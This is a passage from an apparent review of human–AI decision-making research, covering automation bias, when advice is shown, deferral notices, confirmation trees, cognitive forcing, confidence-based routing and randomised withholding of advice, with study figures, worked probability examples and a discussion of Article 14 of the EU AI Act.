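If she is blamed twice as heavily for an error after accepting the AI's answer as for one after overriding it, the threshold falls to one third, and she changes her mind only when the AI is more than twice as likely to be right as she is. She misses some good advice, but if she judges the chances correctly, every change she makes raises her expected accuracy, so she never falls below her unaided baseline. An employer who wants to protect that baseline should therefore worry more about penalties for overriding than about penalties for agreeing, though heavy penalties for agreeing would make the AI useless.

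### Before or after a first answer

The layout also determines when the person sees the advice. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists who each looked for 33 possible findings in 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the image. The other eight had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the assessment and could then revise it.

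When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who committed to an answer first. The extra influence worked in both directions. Accuracy on the findings that radiologists usually agree about was as follows:

| AI's assessment shown | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With the image | 96% | 62% |
| After a provisional diagnosis | 94% | 66% |

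Overall accuracy was 91% when the assessment was shown immediately, 90% when it was shown later, and 94% for the AI alone. With so few participants, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

There was no group without AI, but the provisional diagnoses serve nearly the same purpose. Radiologists who recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's changed only 70 of 10,560 answers afterwards, so their first answers must also have been about 90% accurate. They almost always kept their own answer when the AI disagreed. This preserved their unaided accuracy, but they gained almost nothing from the AI, although it was more accurate than they were.

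Fogliato and colleagues report that earlier experiments had mixed results on having people answer before they see the AI's advice. In one, people's predictions were slightly better. In another, people relied less on wrong advice, and in a third, the order had no effect.

*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of AI in medical diagnosis, included clinicians who used only conventional resources. They scored 75%, compared with 85% for those who got the AI's opinion first and 82% for those who got it second. The three-point difference between the two orders was not significant, but clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored 87%, so the order that gave it more influence had the advantage. A less accurate AI might have reversed the result.

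In both studies, the person still had to decide what to do with the advice. Other designs take independent answers from the person and the AI and combine them by a rule. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), for example, a second person breaks ties.

### Telling people that the AI has deferred

When an AI system defers a case to a person, it can withhold the AI's answer from her. Designers usually estimate how well this will work from people's past unaided answers, assuming that someone who sees no recommendation will behave as she would without any AI.

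In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption by asking 198 people whether each of 80 photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The AI had deferred to a human on all 80, but the message beside the photograph varied. Figures marked "about" are calculated from their reported averages.

| Message beside the photograph | Accuracy |
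|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

People did 3.5 points better when they knew that the AI had deferred, even though this gave them no clue to whether the photograph contained an animal. Bondi and colleagues think people inferred that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder. The researchers didn't record how long people took, so people may have taken longer to get the better results. If so, the finding would only partly support the claim that people who are free to ignore AI advice do no worse than they would alone.

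Seeing only the AI's prediction raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points when the prediction was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. The photographs that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, so people were already likely to agree with the AI when it was right. Its prediction therefore had more room to lower their accuracy than to raise it.

A newer study found that a deferral notice can do harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 US clinicians descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure. Any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease could be the cause, and each needs its own treatment. The clinicians judged three patients alone and then six with an AI that scored all three diseases. For about half of the clinicians, chosen at random,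 the system replaced the scores that were likely to mislead with the message "the model defers to you".

The results concern only those misleading scores, about 89% of which were wrong.

| | Right treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI's score shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

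Hiding the bad scores removed the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed significantly more needed treatments than they had alone. They did so even though they had no recommendation to follow on these diseases and had ticked a box to confirm that a deferral meant the AI "may or may not" believe the patient had the disease. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians read the deferral as a sign that the disease was absent, or that the scores still on the screen drew their attention to the other diseases. In Bondi and colleagues' experiment, the AI had only one prediction to give or withhold, so no other predictions competed for attention.

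The drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that deferral was harmless. Every clinician judged the unaided cases first, so tiredness or hurry by the end may have contributed to the drop. In an exploratory analysis, clinicians who had used such tools before returned to their unaided accuracy when the AI deferred. They were also older and more often physicians, so experience with AI may not be the reason.

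Telling people about the AI's role may matter less when the AI and the person hand each other whole tasks. The review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) cites a study by Hemmer and others in which people performed better when the AI delegated tasks to them, whether or not they knew about the delegation.

### When only hard cases reach the person

Deferral also changes which cases people see. Individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time on the wider set of photographs that Bondi and colleagues used to tune their system. On the deferred photographs, participants who saw no message, and so had no advice to affect their answers, were right 58.4% of the time. The system had deferred about 1% of the photographs, and the researchers then chose 80 of those so that the AI was wrong on half. The participants were also different people from the volunteers, so the two figures don't isolate the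 effect of difficulty.

Suppose a reviewer is right on 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, and nine cases in ten are easy. Alone, she scores 91.5%. Then an AI takes over the easy cases and sends her the hard ones with advice. If the advice raises her accuracy on hard cases to 65%, she is doing better on them than before, but a manager who compares her overall score before and after will see a drop of 26.5 points.

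The same mistake can hide harm. If the AI's advice lowered her accuracy on hard cases to 50%, the manager might blame the difficulty of the cases. In both situations, the only fair baseline is how accurate people are without help on the cases that the AI passed on. Jabbour and colleagues used such a baseline, and so did Jain and colleagues in the fact-checking study.

Selecting cases can still make people do worse by leaving them too little time for the hard ones. Bondi and colleagues estimate that people need about a second for an easy photograph and five to ten for a difficult one. Someone who averages just over a second per photograph across the full set can spend ten seconds on a hard one because so few are hard. If her employer keeps the same quota after the AI has removed the easy photographs, she has about a second for each one that needs ten. She may then do worse than she did before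 the AI arrived, even if she ignores all the AI's advice about them.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, lending and policing, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, decide not to use it at all, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

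These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the areas the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

A shortlist that accepts no other answer would be hard to reconcile with the power to override. It is harder to object to a default that requires a long justification form to override, or to a review process that allows one second per case, because the person can still override the AI in both. The requirement about automation bias concerns what people know, but warnings did not stop wrong verdicts from misleading the raters in Jain and colleagues' study.

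Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) makes two objections to these policies. First, they have little basis in evidence, since most research suggests that people can't reliably catch an algorithm's errors and biases. Second, they do harm by creating a false sense of security. Governments adopt algorithms they might otherwise have rejected, and the vendors and policymakers responsible face less pressure when the algorithms go wrong.

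The first objection does not apply to all government work. The law students who reviewed default judgments with an AI made fewer mistakes than those without one. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, which could be read as requiring conditions like theirs, with time and evidence to check each verdict. But nobody yet knows whether the court's own staff, who have less time, would do as well.

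An agency could answer this objection for its own system by testing staff on the same cases with and without the AI. Even if the results were good, Green's second objection would still apply if the agency blamed reviewers for every error they had been free to override.

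## Procedures that keep the unaided judgement in play

A system can ensure that a person does no worse than she would alone by using the answer she recorded before seeing the AI's, but then the AI contributes nothing. The AI can improve results only by changing some answers, and Peng and colleagues proved that no fixed rule for this is safe in every setting unless the AI steps in only when it is completely certain. Every other procedure is safe only under some condition that someone has to check.

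### A second person to settle disagreements

In 2023, Andersen and colleagues proposed one such procedure in *Confirmation trees*. A person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person makes the final judgement. Researchers now call this a hybrid confirmation tree.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, work out how accurate it is on yes-or-no questions. Let h be the accuracy of each person and a that of the AI, and suppose that all their errors are independent. The tree gives the right answer in three situations:

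- The first person and the AI are both right, with probability ha.
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong and the second person is right, with probability h(1 − a)h.
- The first person is wrong, the AI is right and the second person is right, with probability (1 − h)ah.

These add up to

h[h + 2a(1 − h)].

The tree's accuracy minus one person's accuracy, h, is h(1 − h)(2a − 1), where a is the AI's accuracy. The tree therefore does at least as well as one person exactly when a is at least 1/2. This means the AI can help even when it is less accurate than the people. If the people are right 75% of the time and the AI 70%, the tree is right 82.5% of the time.

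In that example, the first person and the AI disagree on 40% of cases, so the tree takes 1.4 human judgements per case. The guarantee is about performance in the same time, but the tree uses extra labour, which would also have helped without an AI. A panel in which a third person votes only if the first two disagree would be right 84.4% of the time but take about 2.4 judgements per case. Without the AI, an employer could average 1.4 judgements per case by sending a random 29% of cases to such a panel and the rest to one person, and accuracy would be 77.7%. The extra labour could therefore account for 2.7 of the 7.5 points that the tree gains.

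If the AI is worthless and only tosses a coin, the tree is right 75% of the time, the same as one person, but takes 50% more labour.

### Cases that divide people

People's errors are rarely independent, since some cases are hard for everyone, but the tree can be compared with a single person without assuming independence. On yes-or-no questions, the tree gives the majority answer of the two people and the AI. If the two people are drawn at random from the same pool, the AI's answer decides the result only where they would disagree, and in those cases a single person from the pool would be right half the time. So the tree does at least as well as one person exactly when the AI is right on at least half of the cases where two people would disagree.

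The tree can do worse than one person alone even when the AI's overall accuracy is high. Suppose people and the AI are always right on 70% of cases. On the other 30%, each person is right half the time and the AI 40% of the time, with independent errors. Overall, the AI is then right on 82% of cases, the tree on 83.5%, and one person alone on 85%.

If two people tend to make the same mistakes, they disagree less often, so the tree has fewer chances to improve on their individual judgements. The person in the earlier example, who was right on 95% of easy questions and 55% of hard ones, would be right 80.9% of the time in a tree with an equally able colleague and an AI that is right 70% of the time on both kinds. Errors that people share with the AI can do more damage. On trick questions that people get right 30% of the time and the AI 20%, the tree would be right only 17% of the time.

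The tree can also make an expert's results worse. If their errors are independent, an expert who is right 90% of the time, a novice who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 70% of the time would together be right 83.4% of the time. That is much better than the novice would do alone, but worse than the expert would. The order of the two people doesn't affect accuracy, but putting the expert second would save her time, because she would see only the 46% of cases on which the novice and the AI disagreed.

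### The tree compared with advice

*Beyond AI advice* compared the tree with ordinary AI advice on ten datasets, which contained more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The tree was more accurate on all ten, by an average of about 4.5 percentage points. Some of this gain came from extra labour, because the tree needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases.

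The AI was right on 77% of the cases. The table shows the difference between each procedure's accuracy and that of unaided people. The figures for advice are calculated by subtraction.

| Procedure | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | 5.5 points better | 5.3 points worse |
| Confirmation tree | 15.9 points better | 17.2 points worse |

Both procedures did better than unaided people overall. At these rates, the tree would do worse than unaided people if the AI were right in fewer than about 52% of cases, close to the 50% the formula gives.

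When the AI disagreed with them, people with advice mostly kept their own answers. They adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. The second person in the tree, who had not seen the AI's answer, gave the same answer 71% of the time when the AI was right, but a different one only 47% of the time when it was wrong. Her agreement with the AI's wrong answers came from making the same mistakes independently.

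The tree is therefore a poor way to catch rare dangerous outputs that the AI labels safe, because both people have to notice the danger to overrule it. The paper that gives the formula describes a remedy, which is to make the AI flag more cases. If it flagged everything, an output would pass only when both people judged it safe. That would catch more dangerous outputs, but it would also cause more false alarms and require a second judgement on every output that the first person considered safe.

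The researchers simulated these trees by combining judgements that people had already made separately. If people actually worked in such a tree, the first person might try less hard because she knew that others would catch her mistakes, and the second might guess that the AI had disagreed with a colleague.

The tree was also less accurate than the AI alone in all six datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, though it beat a three-person majority vote by 2.3 to 10.4 points with 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. People in *Beyond AI advice* could spot fake hotel reviews only 51% of the time, so the tree's second person was close to guessing, and some forms of explained advice therefore beat the tree.

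### Recording a first answer

Having one person record an answer, see the AI's and then decide whether to change her own takes less labour. This preserves her first answer, but she can still replace a right answer with a wrong one. To keep her from doing worse than she would alone, the system has to use the first answer or limit when she can revise it. The confirmation tree is one such limit, because the AI can overturn a person's answer only if another person agrees with the AI. Another would be to allow revisions only in the kinds of cases where past revisions have raised accuracy.

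A rater's first answer must also be as good as the one she would have given without the AI. If she has ten minutes and reading the advice takes two, she has to commit to that answer after eight, so using it would mean using a rushed judgement. If she gets the full ten minutes before reading the advice, she spends twelve minutes on the task, two more than she would have had alone.

Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation seems to help people resist bad advice. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment in which student teachers chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. When the recommendation was misleading, those who chose before seeing it were more accurate, and copied it less often, than those who saw it first. Those who saw it first also did worse than a group without AI. The researchers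 warn against treating that last difference as the effect of the AI, because the unaided group did not go through the same review steps.

### Making people think before they accept

Asking people for their own answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting a decision so that people think the case through instead of accepting the first plausible answer. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis serve the same purpose.

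Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested such procedures on 199 online workers who looked at pictures of meals. The workers had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the pictures. Some workers saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, clicking a button or waiting 30 seconds. The table shows how often workers found the right ingredient.

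| Condition | All pictures | Pictures the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

With forcing, workers were more than three times as accurate where the AI was wrong, but still 22 percentage points less accurate than unaided workers. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so workers must have used the AI's correct suggestions less. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the pictures, which implies that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to about 67%. With or without forcing, workers who had the AI's help did better on average than unaided workers on this mix of pictures. They would have done worse than unaided workers if the AI had been wrong much more often.

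The forcing row combines all three designs, whose results did not differ significantly. If workers who answered first did about as badly as the others when the AI was wrong, many of them must have abandoned a correct answer after seeing the AI's suggestion.

Workers found the forcing designs more complex than simple explanations, and tended to dislike and distrust the designs that best protected them from wrong suggestions. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers, including the best replacement, from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy mental effort. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change. An employer who adopts forcing may therefore find that the reviewers who most need it benefit least and look for ways around it.

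Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people give to language models, cites research in which forcing may have worsened automation bias. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption can increase people's mental load and lower their performance.

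Making the advice easier to check may help more than making people pause. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task. The quoted passages that helped the law students and the displays that showed raters only evidence both made checking easier. Forced pauses and easier checking make failure rarer, but a person can still drop a right answer.

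### Routing by confidence

Routing divides the cases between the AI and a person, and the AI can't persuade her if she doesn't see its answers to the cases it sends her. Provided she is as accurate on those cases as she would be without routing, the combined results are at least as accurate as hers alone if and only if the AI at least matches her accuracy on the cases it keeps.

The AI's accuracy on the cases it keeps isn't enough to show whether routing helps. Suppose it keeps 80% of cases and is right on 95% of them, while the person is right on 60% of the rest, for an overall score of 88%. Routing helps if she would have been right on 93% of the cases the AI kept, because she would have scored 86.4% alone, but it does harm if she would have been right on 97% of them, because she would have scored 89.6%. Someone therefore has to collect unaided human answers on cases where the AI is confident,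 which is the work that routing is supposed to save.

The AI's confidence can also be a poor guide. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, it was high for most of the questions that the AI got wrong and people got right.

A system can combine the person's answer with the machine's, weighting each by its confidence, instead of handing over whole cases. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) did this for forecasts about neuroscience. The people were less accurate than the language models, but adding their judgements improved the result. The method requires people and models to find different cases difficult and to be more confident when they are more likely to be right.

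*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) examines how different a person's errors must be from the AI's for combining their answers to beat the better of the two. It claims that once the correlation between their errors passes a threshold, no rule that uses only the two answers and the confidence in each can do so. Always using the better one's answer would still match the better one's performance, so a person who is better than the AI could stay at her baseline by ignoring the AI.

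In the image-labelling data, the 2,153 human-AI pairs below the threshold outperformed their better member by an average of 4.2 points. The 1,847 pairs above it did so by an average of only 0.3 points, which was not significant.

The practical lesson is plausible, but the claim of impossibility is probably too strong. In the standard version of the paper's model, each member has a noisy signal about the truth, and the two signals are jointly normal with correlation r. If the members are equally accurate, adding their signals makes the evidence stronger by a factor of √(2/(1 + r)), so there is some gain unless r is exactly 1. In one of the paper's examples, two radiologists are each right 75% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Combining their signals this way would raise their accuracy by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

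The paper's simple formula for the threshold is also reliable only when both members are close to guessing. Its threshold rises with accuracy, but according to the paper, near-perfect members need errors that are almost unrelated. A designer would do better to measure the gain on her own cases than to rely on the formula.

### Switching the advice off at random

How well these procedures work depends on facts about the AI and the people that may change, such as how accurate the AI is on cases where people disagree. An employer can keep checking by hiding the advice on a random share of cases, scoring all the answers against the truth, and withdrawing the advice wherever people do worse with it. METR similarly used coin flips to decide whether developers could use AI on each task.

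This tests the guarantee directly and works with any display, but it is slow. Suppose people are right 80% of the time alone and the employer hides the advice on 10% of cases. The table shows how many cases are needed for a 90% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy, using a one-sided 5% test and assuming independent judgements. The last column gives the number of extra errors the advice will have caused by then.

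| Drop in accuracy with advice | Cases needed | Extra errors by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1,600 | 140 |
| 5 points | 6,200 | 280 |
| 2 points | 38,300 | 690 |

If a reviewer judges 50 cases a day, it would take about six weeks to detect a ten-point drop in accuracy and three years to detect a two-point drop. The smaller drop would therefore do more total damage before anyone noticed it. It would take less time with a team, but someone would still have to establish the right answer to every case in the comparison.

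Harm that affects only one kind of case takes even longer to find. If a five-point drop affects a category that makes up 15% of the work, the employer needs about 41,000 cases to detect it. Testing 20 categories separately would produce one false alarm on average even if the advice did no harm, and checking the results every week would produce more. A false alarm deprives people of useful advice, though it doesn't make them do worse than they would alone.

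Hiding good advice lowers accuracy. If the advice raises accuracy by eight points, hiding it in a tenth of cases lowers overall accuracy by 0.8 points.

The employer also has to decide whether people see the advice before the results are in. If people see it until it proves harmful, they may spend years doing worse than they would alone. If the employer withholds it until it passes a non-inferiority test, people stay near their baseline on cases outside the test but wait longer for advice that may help. Only the second policy comes close to guaranteeing that people do no worse than they would alone, and advice that passes could still lower accuracy by less than the test's margin or have passed by luck.

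Past advice can distort the comparison by affecting people's unaided answers. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* had people classify tissue samples with recommendations from a biased AI and then without them. The researchers expected people to keep making the AI's mistakes after the recommendations stopped, as Vicente and Matute had found in an earlier study. If reviewers do this on the cases where the advice is hidden, their unaided accuracy will look too low, which will make the advice look better than it is.

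The effect of advice is hardest to monitor on rare dangerous outputs. Suppose one output in a thousand is dangerous, and reviewers miss 20% of these alone and 40% with advice. An employer that hid the advice on a tenth of cases would need about 400 dangerous outputs, and so about 400,000 reviewed outputs, to have a 90% chance of detecting even this doubling. Planting known dangerous outputs among the ordinary ones, like the planted errors that Yin and colleagues propose, would be much faster, provided they are as hard to spot as the real ones.
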